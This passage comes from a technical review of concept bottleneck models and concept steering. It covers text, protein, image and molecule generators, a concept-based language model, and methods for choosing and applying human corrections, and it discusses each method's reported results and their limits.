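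The text classifier offers a cleaner example of a veto. Sun and colleagues switched off "overpriced" in the Yelp model, reasoning that what counts as expensive varies between people and places. This changed the verdict on 2,726 reviews from negative to positive. In one, the customer praised the lobster tails but complained about the price. A separate language model found a strong complaint about prices in 2,162 of these reviews, or 79%. In the other 564, either that model missed the complaint or the "overpriced" unit had been responding to something else. Switching off "unappetizing food" changed 370 verdicts, and 85% of those reviews complained about the food. Both deletions therefore mostly affected the intended reviews, but Sun and colleagues do not report how many of the new verdicts matched the customers' own ratings.

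### Editing the properties of proteins

Some properties of a protein can be calculated exactly, whereas judging whether a text is "about sport" takes another model. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. In *Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design*, Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) built a concept layer into a protein language model. The model learns to fill in masked letters using the rest of the chain, rather than writing from left to right.

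The network first summarises the whole chain in one vector and predicts 718 concepts from it. These include the species, the protein's function, its place in the cell, and 14 physical and chemical properties that software can compute from the letters. The model multiplies each predicted value by a learned vector for that concept, and these products together form the known part. A second network produces an unknown part for each position in the chain. One linear layer then combines the two parts to score the possible letters.

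Ismail and colleagues train the model with three losses, which measure errors in predicting the masked letters, errors in predicting the concepts, and overlap between the known and unknown parts. The overlap loss pushes the cosine similarity between the two parts towards zero, which is simpler than the adversarial training in Sun and colleagues' model. Ismail and colleagues also train the final layer separately, on true concept values, so that it can't learn from leaked information.

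An edit takes three steps:

1. The software estimates which letters do most to hold the property back, and masks 5% of the chain there.
2. The user sets the concept to its highest or lowest value.
3. The model fills the gaps.

Ismail and colleagues compared the concept model with two conditional models of similar size, trained on the same data, which receive the desired properties as extra input but can learn to ignore it. For each of the 14 computable properties, they tried to raise the value in the 10,000 proteins where it was lowest and lower it in the 10,000 where it was highest. The concept model moved the property in the right direction almost every time, at least 15% more often than the others, and its average change was about three times as large. When asked to change both water-repellence and electric charge, it moved both the right way in 94% of cases, compared with about 25% expected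 by chance. The next best model was 34% behind.

Some of this advantage could have come from choosing the right letters to mask, since that choice alone doubled the effect in a separate test on 50 proteins. One of the two conditional models masked random letters, but the other chose them by the same method as the concept model and still did much worse, so the concept layer itself seems to help. The changes are modest in absolute terms. In the 50-protein test, one edit moved a property by 0.04 on average, on a scale where 0 is the lowest value in the training data and 1 is the highest.

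The researchers also tried to make siltuximab, an approved antibody drug, less water-repellent by changing at most five of its amino acids. The concept model came second to LaMBO-2, which was trained specifically to change that property. This is a good result, since the concept model also had to learn 717 other concepts.

These are the best-measured edits of the kind, but they are also easy ones. Aromaticity, for example, is the share of three letters in the chain, and the concept layer can give those letters a constant bonus. Nobody in this study tested whether setting a molecular function produces a protein that performs it. Encouragingly, editing also worked beyond the 14 properties. Setting the species concept for rice to ten times its maximum turned most non-rice proteins into ones that a classifier labeled as rice, and the same method worked for human proteins.

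As in the invented X-ray system, an editor can tell from the final layer's weights which edits will have little effect. To test this, Ismail and colleagues deliberately impaired one model's training so that it could hardly learn aromaticity. The weights from that concept to the letters were all close to zero, and setting the concept changed nothing. But large weights do not guarantee that an edit will work. The researchers acknowledge that information about a concept can remain in the unknown part despite the overlap loss, and that the model's output may then not depend on the concept's value.

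### Steerling-8B

Two of the protein researchers, Aya Abdelsalam Ismail and Julius Adebayo, co-founded Guide Labs, a San Francisco start-up that has built a general language model on the same principle. The company announced the model's release in *Steerling-8B* (February 2026). All the results below come from the company's own publications.

Steerling-8B generates text in blocks of 64 tokens. Each block starts out masked, and the model fills in the positions in any order before moving to the next. Its list of 33,732 named concepts is far longer than those of earlier models. Guide Labs extracted the list from millions of documents and trained an annotator to label about 11 billion passages. A label records only that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage. The model therefore predicts a probability p for each token and combines them as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)… to get the probability that the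 concept occurs at least once. For example, two tokens at 0.5 each would give 0.75. Training compares this combined probability with the label.

The concept module splits the hidden state h into three parts:

h = known + unknown + remainder

The known part is a sum of vectors, one for each named concept, weighted by how active the concept is. The unknown part is a similar sum over 101,196 concepts without labels. One loss trains the unknown part to supply what the named concepts leave out, and another penalises correlation between the two parts. Some unlabelled concepts are easy to name afterwards. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) gives British spelling and typing errors as examples.

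*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described a design without the remainder, so every prediction had to pass through concepts. The company later restored the remainder because, according to its technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, leaving it out made smaller test models less accurate. Their accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, fell from about 0.36 to 0.31.

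The three parts, including the remainder, always add up to exactly the original hidden state. Until somebody makes an edit, the finished model therefore writes what it would write if the final layer read the hidden state directly. Training pushes the model to rely on concepts by sometimes dropping the remainder at random. Guide Labs reports that concepts account for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions to the logits. But this figure counts named and unnamed concepts together, so it doesn't show how much of the text depends on concepts a user could look up and edit.

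### Injecting, suppressing and combining concepts

The Steerling-8B technical report describes a stronger way to steer the model than setting a concept's activation, as users do in Sun and colleagues' model. To inject a concept, the software adds the concept's vector to the hidden state at every still-masked position, in each layer from a chosen layer onwards. The edit thus changes the computation that precedes the concept module. The software scales the strength so that each concept's largest effect on any logit is the same. To combine concepts, it adds their vectors and rescales the sum.

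Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, demonstrates this with an open-ended prompt, "Things to know before you start: 1." Without steering, the model continued with advice on installing PC games on a Mac. When Nguyen injected other concepts, the model continued the same prompt on different subjects.

Suppressing a concept is harder because subtracting it from the logits makes the words it favours less likely but also makes the words it disfavours more likely. When Guide Labs subtracted a concept for publishing, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. To prevent this, the company subtracts only from words that the concept would favour, and also pushes the hidden state away from the concept. This goes further than a veto needs to, because the penalty on those words does not depend on how active the concept was. It can make them rarer than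 they would be in a text where the concept had never come up.

### The cost in text quality

For the technical report, a language model judged steered texts on 72 randomly chosen concepts. It gave one score from 0 to 2 for how strongly the concept was present and another for writing quality. The harmonic mean of the two scores is low if either is low. In the prompting condition, the concept's name and description came before the prompt.

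| Model stage | Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After main training | None | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| After main training | Prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| After main training | Injection | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After further training | Injection | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Injection brings out the concept more strongly than prompting does, but it lowers the quality of the writing. Prompting has the best overall score, even compared with the improved model, for which Guide Labs gives no prompting score. The company deserves credit for publishing a comparison that is unfavorable to its product.

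After the main training, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strong the injection. Guide Labs attributed this to the absence of injected concepts during training. The further training therefore included short phases that trained the model to respond to injections. In test runs that differed only in these phases, including them raised the concept score slightly, from 1.208 to 1.244, and raised quality from 0.989 to 1.139.

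Nguyen's evaluation covers 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. Steering raised the concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered quality from 1.633 to 1.371. Nguyen describes both resulting scores as high, but if the scale is again 0 to 2, a concept score of 0.783 is less than half the maximum. This evaluation does not compare steering with prompting, and neither set of scores covers combinations of concepts, although Nguyen presents "concept algebra" as the main attraction.

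Outsiders can run the model, and Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?* describes doing so on a desktop machine. They cannot easily repeat the training because Guide Labs has not released the training code. In a forum post also titled *Steerling-8B*, the writer objects that training concept activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable while the concepts have no causal effect on its output. The objection is too strong, since every active concept adds to the logits and the steering scores show that injecting a concept changes the text. But injection uses a concept's vector at a strength the user picks, so it can work well even if the concept's ordinary activation, which a person would read and correct, has little influence on the output.

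### Steering is easier to show than correction

Nearly all of these experiments push a model towards a chosen target. Sun and colleagues' generator starts with no text, and Nguyen's prompts are deliberately vague. Neither case involves an input that the model has misread, so there is nothing to correct. The protein edits start from a real input, but they are meant to change the protein, not to correct a mistake the model made about it.

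A method that works for steering may not work for correction. Steering can set a unit to whatever value works, such as 100 for a topic or ten times the maximum for a species. A correction should work at the value the unit would have had if the model had processed the input correctly, but that value may be too weak to outweigh what the rest of the network has extracted from the same input. A correction must also leave the other facts in a report unchanged, whereas a text steered towards sport only has to be recognisably about sport.

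Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) comes closest to repairing an output. When the model gives a harmful answer, such as instructions for making explosives, the user looks up which concepts contributed most to it, suppresses them, and generates again. This responds to an actual failure, but the user blocks the concepts only after seeing the bad output. Those concepts may have been accurate, since the prompt may really have been about explosives.

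Sun and colleagues could have run a proper test of correction with the data they had. On AGnews, their generator's concept units picked the wrong topic for 5.6% of the test texts. They could have set the right topic to an ordinary value on just those texts and compared the continuations before and after, which would show whether editing the layer can correct such errors.

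## Editing concepts in image, caption and molecule generators

A concept layer in a language model can act on the scores of particular words, but in an image generator a concept such as "smiling" has no fixed set of pixels, because the mouth may be anywhere in the picture. The editable layer therefore sits earlier in the network, where a list of numbers called a latent vector represents the whole image. The rest of the network has to turn the edited vector into a coherent picture.

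### Where the concept layer sits

*Concept Bottleneck Generative Models* (Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues, 2024) introduced this design, which Ismail and colleagues then adapted to proteins, and tried it in three families of image generator. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses an image into a latent vector and then expands the vector back into an image. The concept layer is at the start of the expanding half. A generative adversarial network (GAN) turns random noise into an image in one pass, and the concept layer supplies its input. A diffusion model removes noise from an image over many steps, and the concept layer sits in the middle of the network that performs each step.

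The layer borrows the two vectors per concept of concept embedding models, here w⁺ for "present" and w⁻ for "absent". It computes both from the latent, along with a probability p that the concept is present, and passes on the mixture

w = p × w⁺ + (1 − p) × w⁻

To switch a concept on, the user sets p to 1, so that only w⁺ goes forward. Another vector, which has no label, serves as a residual channel, and an overlap loss like the protein model's separates it from the concept vectors. Removing this channel from a GAN lowered the share of successful edits from 25.6% to 16.5% and raised the FID, a distance between generated and real images, to 44.1. Ordinary generators score about 9 on the same faces. With the channel, the concept layer barely affected image quality. FID went from 9.0 to 9.1 for a GAN, from 9.1 to 9.3 for a diffusion model and from 8.4 to 8.2 for a VAE.

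To measure steering, Ismail and colleagues trained separate classifiers on real images, each at least 98% accurate. For each concept, they collected 1,000 generated images in which the classifier did not detect that concept. They then switched the concept on, regenerated each image from the same starting point, and counted how often the classifier detected it. The table compares the concept layer with the best standard method of requesting attributes.

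| Generator | Birds, 10 concepts | Faces, 8 concepts | Faces, 40 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | 18.5% → 21.3% | 9.2% → 25.6% | 2.9% → 23.1% |
| Diffusion | 2.7% → 14.8% | 7.2% → 13.8% | 5.4% → 12.6% |
| VAE | 1.2% → 10.7% | 5.9% → 16.3% | 5.3% → 15.5% |

The concept layer scored higher in every comparison, sometimes by a factor of eight or nine, but even at its best, about three in four edits failed. These scores are averages, and success varied widely between attributes. With the GAN, switching on "male" worked 53.7% of the time and "mouth open" only 8.2%. An older conditional GAN did better on "mouth open" (13.5%) and when the researchers changed five attributes at once (55.0% versus 36.0%).

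Diffusion models may score lower because they generate in many steps. *Concept Bottleneck Diffusion for Steerable Generation* argues that a concept layer inside the network suits generators that work in one pass but gives limited control over a long sequence of steps. The paper instead builds the latent space from concept channels, so that the model denoises the concepts directly.

### Why one edit changes other attributes

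Most of these images start from random noise, so nearly all the edits are steering, as with text. A good edit makes the requested attribute appear and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. The steering score above measures only the requested attribute, so an edit that added a smile but also replaced the person would count as a success.

Such side effects come partly from the training data. If most smiling people in the photographs also have raised cheeks, the generator is trained on few examples of one without the other (correlated concepts cause related problems in classifiers). The layer's design also contributes. It computes w⁺ for "smiling" from the entire latent, so that vector can also carry information about make-up or hair. Ismail and colleagues' loss separates the labelled concepts from the unlabelled vector but not from one another.

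The same leakage can make an edit fail. The w⁺ that replaces a neutral expression comes from the latent of a neutral face, and the later layers may pick up traces of the original expression in it. In *A Probabilistic Hard Concept Bottleneck for Steerable Generative Models*, Martínez-García, Vazquez Alvarez and colleagues (2026) attribute this kind of leakage to "soft" concepts, which can take any value between 0 and 1. Their layer passes on only a 0 or a 1 for each concept, and they report that this consistently improves steering. The layer also lets a user generate an image from a list of concepts, without starting from an existing image.

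*CoCo-Bot* (2025) goes further and drops the unlabelled channel, on the grounds that a channel nobody can read limits interpretability. It reports competitive image quality, which is surprising after the jump to 44.1 in the earlier GAN. The two systems also differ in other ways, so the earlier result may be due more to that GAN than to a general need for an unlabelled channel.

Wrong training labels produce another kind of unwanted change. Ismail and colleagues deliberately swapped the labels for two painters, Vincent van Gogh and Thomas Kinkade, in a training set. When they switched on "Kinkade", the model painted in the style of Van Gogh, because the swapped labels had attached Kinkade's name to Van Gogh's paintings.

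### Adding concepts to a finished generator

The original method trains the whole generator together with its concepts. One diffusion model with 155 concepts needed 240 hours of GPU time, and people had to label the training images, although labeling about 20% of them was enough in a test on faces. *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues, 2025) adds the concepts to an existing generator, which stays frozen. It trains on images the generator makes, and an existing classifier can label them.

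Their concept bottleneck autoencoder goes between two layers of the frozen generator:

1. An encoder turns the latent at that point into concept predictions, plus some unlabelled numbers.
2. A decoder rebuilds the latent from both.
3. The remaining layers of the generator draw the image from the rebuilt latent.

The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the latent accurately and predict the right concepts. Training also changes a concept, generates the image and penalises the autoencoder if the change does not appear in it. A user can then edit a predicted concept, and the decoder produces a new latent.

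Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues also offer an optimisation-based intervention, which does not need the decoder. It leaves the concept predictions alone and searches for a nearby latent that would lead the encoder to predict the concepts the user wants. If z is the current latent, Ω the network that reads concepts from it, and c* the desired list of concepts, the search looks for the small change δ that minimises

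loss(Ω(z + δ), c*), with no entry of δ larger than ε

The generator then draws from z + δ. A small ε keeps the new image close to the old one.

In an invented example, the latent has two numbers, (−0.3, 0.2), and Ω computes its score for "smiling" as 4 times the first plus 2 times the second. This gives −0.8, which the logistic function converts to a probability of 31%. With ε at 0.5, the search raises both numbers as far as it can, to (0.2, 0.7), which raises the score to 2.2 and the probability to 90%. If the generator also uses the second number for age, the edit makes the face older as well as making it smile, although changing the first number alone would have raised the probability to 77%. If "old" were on the concept list, c* would include its original value, and the search would tend to preserve it. The search does not do this for attributes that are not on the list.

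The search needs only Ω, a small network that predicts concepts from the latent of a frozen generator. The concept controller, a version of the method that takes less compute, therefore trains only Ω. Unedited images stay exactly the same because the latent never passes through an autoencoder, which might rebuild it imperfectly. Across images of faces and birds, Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues report an average improvement of about 25% over earlier work, with training 4 to 15 times faster.

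### Steering the structure of molecules

*Interpretable and Steerable Molecular Graph Generation using Concept Bottlenecks* (Balaji, Kumar and Varshney, 2026) tests both the built-in layer and the controller on small molecules. The generator is a VAE that treats a molecule as a graph, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, and produces the whole graph at once. The training data contain about 134,000 organic molecules with up to nine non-hydrogen atoms.

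The concepts come from the MACCS keys, a standard chemical checklist of substructures such as a four-membered ring. Software can detect a substructure from the graph, so testing an edit requires no trained classifier. Balaji and colleagues used lists of 10 and 35 concepts. For each length, they made one list of "balanced" concepts, which are neither very rare nor very common, and another that was also chosen for low correlation.

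The built-in layer had little effect on chemical validity. The plain generator produced valid molecules 73.8% of the time, and the versions with the layer did so 68.5% to 74.1% of the time. Molecules generated with the layer also resembled real ones more closely as a group. The concept readings matched the finished molecule in only 62% to 71% of cases with the built-in layer and 64% to 77% with the controller, so even before editing anything, a user would often be misinformed about what the molecule contained.

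To test steering, Balaji and colleagues took 1,000 latents per concept whose molecules lacked the substructure, and switched the concept on. They counted invalid molecules as failures. Changing a single concept can specify an impossible molecule, such as one with a nitrogen–oxygen bond but no oxygen, so they also tested a version that edits the whole list of concepts. It finds the training molecule whose list includes the target and differs from the current list in the fewest entries, then steers towards that list. The table gives the success rate for single edits, then for steering towards the nearest real list. The conditional model receives the desired concepts as an extra input.

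| Concept list | Conditional model | Built-in concept layer | Concept controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, balanced | 16.1% → 18.5% | 32.0% → 35.9% | 18.8% → 9.0% |
| 10, low correlation | 25.1% → 24.3% | 32.5% → 33.8% | 20.0% → 8.8% |
| 35, balanced | 15.4% → 24.7% | 17.8% → 31.5% | 19.0% → 9.2% |
| 35, low correlation | 15.1% → 18.9% | 13.5% → 25.1% | 13.3% → 5.2% |

For single edits, the built-in layer clearly beats the conditional model only on the short lists. Targeting a real combination of concepts nearly doubles the layer's success on the long lists, which suggests that many of the single edits failed because their targets were unlike any molecules in the training data. The controller does worse on these combinations than on single edits, perhaps because it has to change several concepts within the same small limit on δ.

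Removing a substructure was easier than adding one. The built-in layer succeeded in 27% to 57% of single removals. This is expected, because a ring needs every bond to be right and breaking just one can destroy it.

Balaji and colleagues also measured side effects as the share of other concepts that stayed the same. After single additions with the short balanced list, this share was 54.8% for the built-in layer and 78.2% for the conditional model. If each concept were present in exactly half of all molecules, two unrelated molecules would agree on 50% of them on average, so the built-in layer may often have produced a largely different molecule. If invalid molecules count as failures here too, the 54.8% figure overstates the changes. Using low-correlation concepts raised the built-in layer's share to 62.9% on the short list but made little difference on the long one. The controller lets a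 user trade successful additions against keeping other concepts unchanged. On the short balanced list, raising ε from 0.2 to 0.5 increased successful additions from 13.3% to 18.8% but reduced the share of other concepts left unchanged from 77.7% to 66.7%.

The researchers suspect that leakage through their simple concept layer explains the disappointing results, and they plan to switch to the two-vector design. That may help, but Ismail and colleagues used two vectors and still list leakage as a limitation.

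### Starting from concepts that the network has found

All of these methods need a list of concepts in advance. A sparse autoencoder doesn't. It is a network that rewrites another model's internal activations as a much longer list of numbers, mostly zeros, from which it can rebuild the originals. Researchers hope that each number will stand for one recognisable thing. The method needs no labels, but people can't choose which concepts it finds.

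In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) tested how useful such units are for steering. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 units on the image encoder of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. A program named each unit by comparing the images that activated it with CLIP's scores for a list of concepts. To test whether a unit could steer, they set it to a high value and asked LLaVA, a language model that answers questions about images, to say in one word what a blank white picture showed. They scored the answer from 0 to 1 by how close its meaning was to the unit's name.

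In all, 18.8% of the units scored above average both for steering and for how well their name fitted. A low share is to be expected, because the thresholds are averages and many units have to fall below them. However, well-named units were hardly more likely than others to change the output when someone turned them up. About 39% of units had an above-average fit to their name and 44% were above average at steering, so chance alone would put 17% in both groups.

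The autoencoder also lacked many concepts users might want. It covered 96% of a list of 1,197 basic visual concepts, but only 73% and 55% of two longer lists related to its own training images and 28% of 20,000 common English words.

The remedy, CB-SAE, deletes the units with the lowest combined scores and keeps 30,000. It then adds a unit for each concept on the user's list that the remaining units do not cover. CLIP scores training images for these concepts, so people do not have to label the images. One loss trains the new units to match those scores, and another trains them to restore information lost in the pruning. A third loss tests whether the concept encoder can still recover the concepts from the rebuilt activations.

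With LLaVA, the average steering score rose from 0.198 to 0.261 when only the chosen unit was active. With UnCLIP, which draws a new image from an encoded one, it rose only from 0.642 to 0.659. The LLaVA gain comes from the pruning, since the surviving original units average 0.263 and the new ones 0.231. Units were kept partly for their steering ability, so the survivors' average was bound to rise. The new units add coverage of the user's own concepts and still steer better on average than the original units did before pruning. The examples are mixed, as the new unit for "trees" made LLaVA answer "trees", but the one for "canine" produced "computer".

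### Removing an object from a caption

A sparse autoencoder can also support a veto. *CFM* (Concept Foundation Model; Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) applies one to each small patch of an image separately, so a user can see where the model has found each concept. The autoencoder has 8,192 concepts, about 12 of which are active in any patch. Software names the concepts and links general ones to specific ones. For example, "ship" becomes the parent of "sailboat" if it is nearly always active wherever "sailboat" is.

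The researchers then trained a small language model to write captions from this representation. The captions were about as good as those written from the ordinary image encoding. In their example, switching off "cake" removes the cake from the caption but keeps the drink, and switching off "drink" does the reverse. Keyword-guided captioning, by contrast, forces words into the caption. Since the caption describes a real photograph, switching off "cake" could be a correction if the model had detected a cake that wasn't there.

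This demonstration uses selected examples and doesn't measure how often a deleted object stays out of the caption. A deleted cake, for example, might return if concepts for icing or candles are still active, because a language model given candles and a party may well add a cake. Links between concepts could help by letting a user switch off a concept together with its children, but they are not fully reliable. Even among pairs of consistent and related concepts, an AI judge agreed with the direction of the link only 80% of the time.

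### When a classifier judges the edit

Except in the molecular test, the steering scores in this section depend on another neural network's assessment of the output. These scores can mislead when that network resembles the one that supplied the training labels. For example, if the labelling classifier associates lipstick with female faces, a generator trained on its labels may learn to add lipstick when a user switches on "female". Another classifier trained on the same photographs will probably make the same association, so the edit will be scored as a success.

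Searching for a latent carries an extra risk because the method borrows from adversarial attacks, which fool a classifier with small changes to an image that don't alter what a person sees. The search might find a latent that the concept controller classifies as "smiling" even though the face doesn't smile, so the controller's classification can't show that the edit worked. Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues judge the finished images with classifiers other than the one that provided the labels, and they also ran a large user study. Neither check can detect changes to attributes it doesn't cover.

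The overlap is closer in CB-SAE. A small version of CLIP supplies the training labels, a larger version helps to name and grade the units, and the LLaVA model in the main test also uses CLIP to process images. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the naming program being right. For generated images, they avoid relying on CLIP again by using a different network, DINOv2, to compare the steered picture with the 16 images that activate the unit most. This comparison doesn't test whether the unit's name is right, so a unit called "canine" that responds to computers and produces pictures of computers when steered would score well.

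Classifiers can also disagree with people about the same kind of edit. Ismail and colleagues changed "male" and "smiling" in 50 random faces from their VAE and judged that the images matched the edits 87% of the time. In the classifier test, switching on those attributes in the same type of model succeeded in only 14% and 19% of cases. Some of the random faces may already have had the requested attribute, and the paper does not mention hiding the intended answer from the people judging. The classifiers were accurate on real photographs but may have been less accurate on the VAE's output.

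## Choosing which concepts to check and how to apply a correction

The radiologist in the invented example had only three findings to check. The usual bird model has 112 concepts and some models have thousands, so in practice a person checks a handful and leaves the rest as predicted. How much this helps depends a good deal on how the software picks the concepts to check.

### Uncertainty and effect on the output

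The simplest policy is to pick concepts at random. Another is to pick the concept with the most uncertain prediction, the one whose probability is closest to 0.5. A third is to pick the concept with the most influence on the output.

Ranking concepts by uncertainty can give the opposite order from ranking them by their weight in the final stage. Suppose a model gives three concepts probabilities of 0.55, 0.80 and 0.98, and the final stage multiplies these by weights of 0.1, 2 and 3 and adds the results. The first concept is the most uncertain, but correcting it would change the score by at most 0.055. The third has the largest weight, but the model is already almost sure of it. Multiplying the weight by p(1 − p), a measure of uncertainty, takes both into account and ranks the second concept first.

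| Concept | Probability p | Weight | p(1 − p) | p(1 − p) × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.248 | 0.025 |
| Second | 0.80 | 2 | 0.160 | 0.320 |
| Third | 0.98 | 3 | 0.020 | 0.059 |

The second concept ranks first by a wide margin. It has an 80% chance of being present, in which case a correction raises the score by 0.4, and a 20% chance of being absent, in which case a correction lowers the score by 1.6. The average size of the change is 0.64, twice the product in the table. The rule therefore ranks concepts by how far the answer is expected to move the score on average.

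That average is only as accurate as the model's probabilities. If the third concept is absent despite its predicted probability of 0.98, correcting it would lower the score by 2.94, a larger change than any other correction could make. A rule based on uncertainty will leave a confident mistake like this until last.

In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) compared six rules for choosing which of a classifier's concepts to correct, assuming every correction was right. On the bird task, halving the error took 43 corrections in random order but 12 when the most uncertain concepts were corrected first. On photographs of skin disease, the best practical rule was expected change in the output. This rule runs the final stage with a concept set to 0 and again with it set to 1, measures how far the output probabilities move each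 time, and weights the two results by the model's predicted probability of each value. It improved on random order by less than the uncertainty rule did on the bird task.

No rule for choosing which concepts to check was best in every setting. One rule picks the concept expected to reduce the output's uncertainty the most. It did worse than random selection on synthetic data where each class had its own distinctive concepts, but it was the best practical rule when classes came in groups of ten with similar concepts.

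The advantage over random order also shrinks when a person can check a whole group of concepts with one question, such as all those about wing colour. On the bird task, which has 28 of these groups, Shin and colleagues needed to check 11 groups to halve the error when they chose groups at random, and 7 when they chose by uncertainty.

Picking the concepts with the largest actual errors worked exceptionally well in these experiments, but it requires knowing the right answers. A person reading an editable list of concepts can sometimes do something similar, because an obvious mistake stands out whatever probability the model gives it. The experiments don't test that ability, because a program chooses every concept.

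### The cost of asking

Some answers are more expensive than others. Almost anyone can see a pacemaker on a chest X-ray, while other findings need a radiologist. Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, include this cost in the score that decides which concept to ask about next:

score = α × uncertainty + β × effect on the output − γ × cost

After each answer, the software recalculates the scores. The developers tune the weights α, β and γ on held-out data, so the policy needs very little training. The policy adds its terms instead of multiplying them, so it can pick a concept that is very uncertain but hardly matters. The effect term averages the output probability over the possible answers and compares that average with the current probability, so a large rise for one answer and a large fall for another can cancel out.

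Chauhan and colleagues tested the policy on birds, knees and chest X-rays, again with answers from the datasets. For the chest X-rays, they consulted medical experts and assigned effort scores of 1, 3 and 10 to easy, moderate and difficult findings. The policy beat any fixed order of questions on all three tasks, and taking effort into account further improved the trade-off between accuracy and effort. The size of the gain is unclear, because the paper reports it as 5–10% after five answers in one place and 20–25% in another. A more elaborate policy, trained by reinforcement learning, was no better than random order on the chest X-rays but slightly ahead on the knees after the first few questions.

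One of their examples shows a problem with the test. For a photograph of a bird with its wings closed, the policy selected two concepts to check: the wing shape and the colour under the tail, which was in shadow. The model's uncertainty about both was reasonable, but a person looking at the photograph could not see them either. The program could supply the answers from the dataset's species-level labels, so some of the measured gain comes from answers that nobody could have given from the picture. Any policy based on uncertainty is prone to this, because a model's uncertainty is often high where the image is unclear. A higher cost for concepts that are hard to see in a given picture could make such questions less likely, but here each concept has the same cost in every picture.

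Having a person check a few concepts can also take less work than handing them the whole case. Skirzyński and colleagues use a model that checks Sudoku boards through 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. When the model can't determine whether a board is valid, a person checks the two most informative concepts, such as the first block and the fifth row, instead of the whole board. This saves work only if those answers are enough to determine whether the board is valid.

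All these policies assume that the person answers correctly. *DeCoDe* (He, Zou and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, uses simulated experts who make mistakes, and trains a model to choose between its own answer, an expert's answer and a combination of the two.

### What number to enter

After a person answers "yes" or "no", the software has to convert the answer into a number. If the final stage normally receives only 0s and 1s, the software can enter 1 or 0 directly. Many models instead pass on raw scores, which can be any size. A raw score of 1 corresponds to a 73% probability that the concept is present, so entering 1 for "yes" would indicate only mild confidence.

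In 2020, Koh and colleagues corrected a concept by setting its score to a percentile of its scores in the training data, the 95th if the concept was present and the 5th if it was absent. In *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues point out that if the model's score is already above the 95th percentile, confirming that the concept is present lowers the score.

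A third option is to add a fixed amount, δ, to the existing score. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* compares this with harsher edits, setting δ to the 90th percentile of the model's positive concept scores. The classifier scores an image and each class name on the same list of concepts, then picks the class whose scores best match the image's. The table gives results for the 50,000 test images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

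| Edit | Accuracy | Errors fixed | Correct answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.74% | – | – |
| Add 0.5 × δ to concepts labelled present | 87.06% | 41.08% | 2.67% |
| Add δ | 84.69% | 51.06% | 7.80% |
| Add 2 × δ | 77.26% | 52.81% | 17.28% |
| Set all other concepts to 0 | 50.73% | 26.96% | 43.96% |
| Replace every score with 0 or 1 | 49.41% | 45.71% | 49.76% |

The weakest edit fixed about 3,750 errors and broke about 1,090 correct answers. Stronger edits fixed more errors, but the model starts with more than four correct answers for every wrong one, so breaking even a modest share of the correct answers soon outweighs the errors fixed. Replacing every score with 0 or 1 fixed nearly half the errors but lowered accuracy by 32 points. This replacement discards how strongly each concept was present and treats any concept missing from the labels as absent.

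The benefit depends on raising the right concepts. To test whether raising so many scores helped for some reason unrelated to their meaning, the researchers shuffled the labels. Each image still had the same number of concepts raised, and each concept still came up equally often overall, but the labels no longer matched the concepts they edited. Accuracy fell slightly on ImageNet, to 81.08%. On the birds, the real labels had raised accuracy from 76.46% to 83.16%, and the shuffled ones lowered it to 53.54%.

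It may still overstate what a person could achieve. The labels came from an automatic object detector, which checked each training image only for concepts on the list for that image's true class. If the test labels were made the same way, they partly reveal the true class. Another experiment in the paper supports this suspicion, because deleting the concepts that the detector hadn't checked for, without using any of its findings, raised ImageNet accuracy from 81.91% to 86.46%. The shuffling test can't rule out this explanation, because shuffling also destroys the information about the class.

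The edit also differs from an ordinary correction because it raises every concept labelled present, including those the model had already detected correctly, and never lowers one the model wrongly detected.

### Passing a correction on to related concepts

A bird with a yellow body probably also has a yellow crown. In an ordinary concept bottleneck model, correcting the body colour does not change the predicted crown colour, so the person has to correct both.

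The model built by Vandenhirtz and colleagues predicts a score for each concept and also how the scores vary together, using a multivariate normal distribution. When a person corrects concept A, a related concept B changes too:

change in B = (covariance of A and B ÷ variance of A) × change in A

In an invented example, the score for a yellow body is −1 (a probability of 27%) and the score for a yellow crown is −0.5 (38%). The variance of the body score is 1, and its covariance with the crown score is 0.8. A person confirms that the body is yellow, which raises the body score by 2.6. The crown score then rises by 0.8 × 2.6 ≈ 2.1 to 1.6, which raises the probability of a yellow crown from 38% to 83%.

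The figure of 2.6 comes from the researchers' alternative to percentiles. The software moves the score in the direction of the correction until it reaches the edge of a 99% confidence region around the original prediction, which is about 2.6 standard deviations away for a single concept. A correction therefore never pushes the score the wrong way, and it can't be large enough to override all the information the model extracted from the image.

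On synthetic data, birds and everyday photographs, this model gained more accuracy from the first few corrections than the alternatives did. An older method that also captures links between concepts by predicting them one after another took 15 times as long to run.

Singhi, Kim and colleagues get a similar effect in *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* by adding a small network to an existing model. After each correction, the network updates all the concepts the person has not yet checked and keeps the person's answers fixed. It learns from simulated corrections on the original training data, so it needs no new labels.

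| Task | Target accuracy | Corrections without realignment | With realignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (28 groups of concepts) | 93.9% | about 24 | about 16 |
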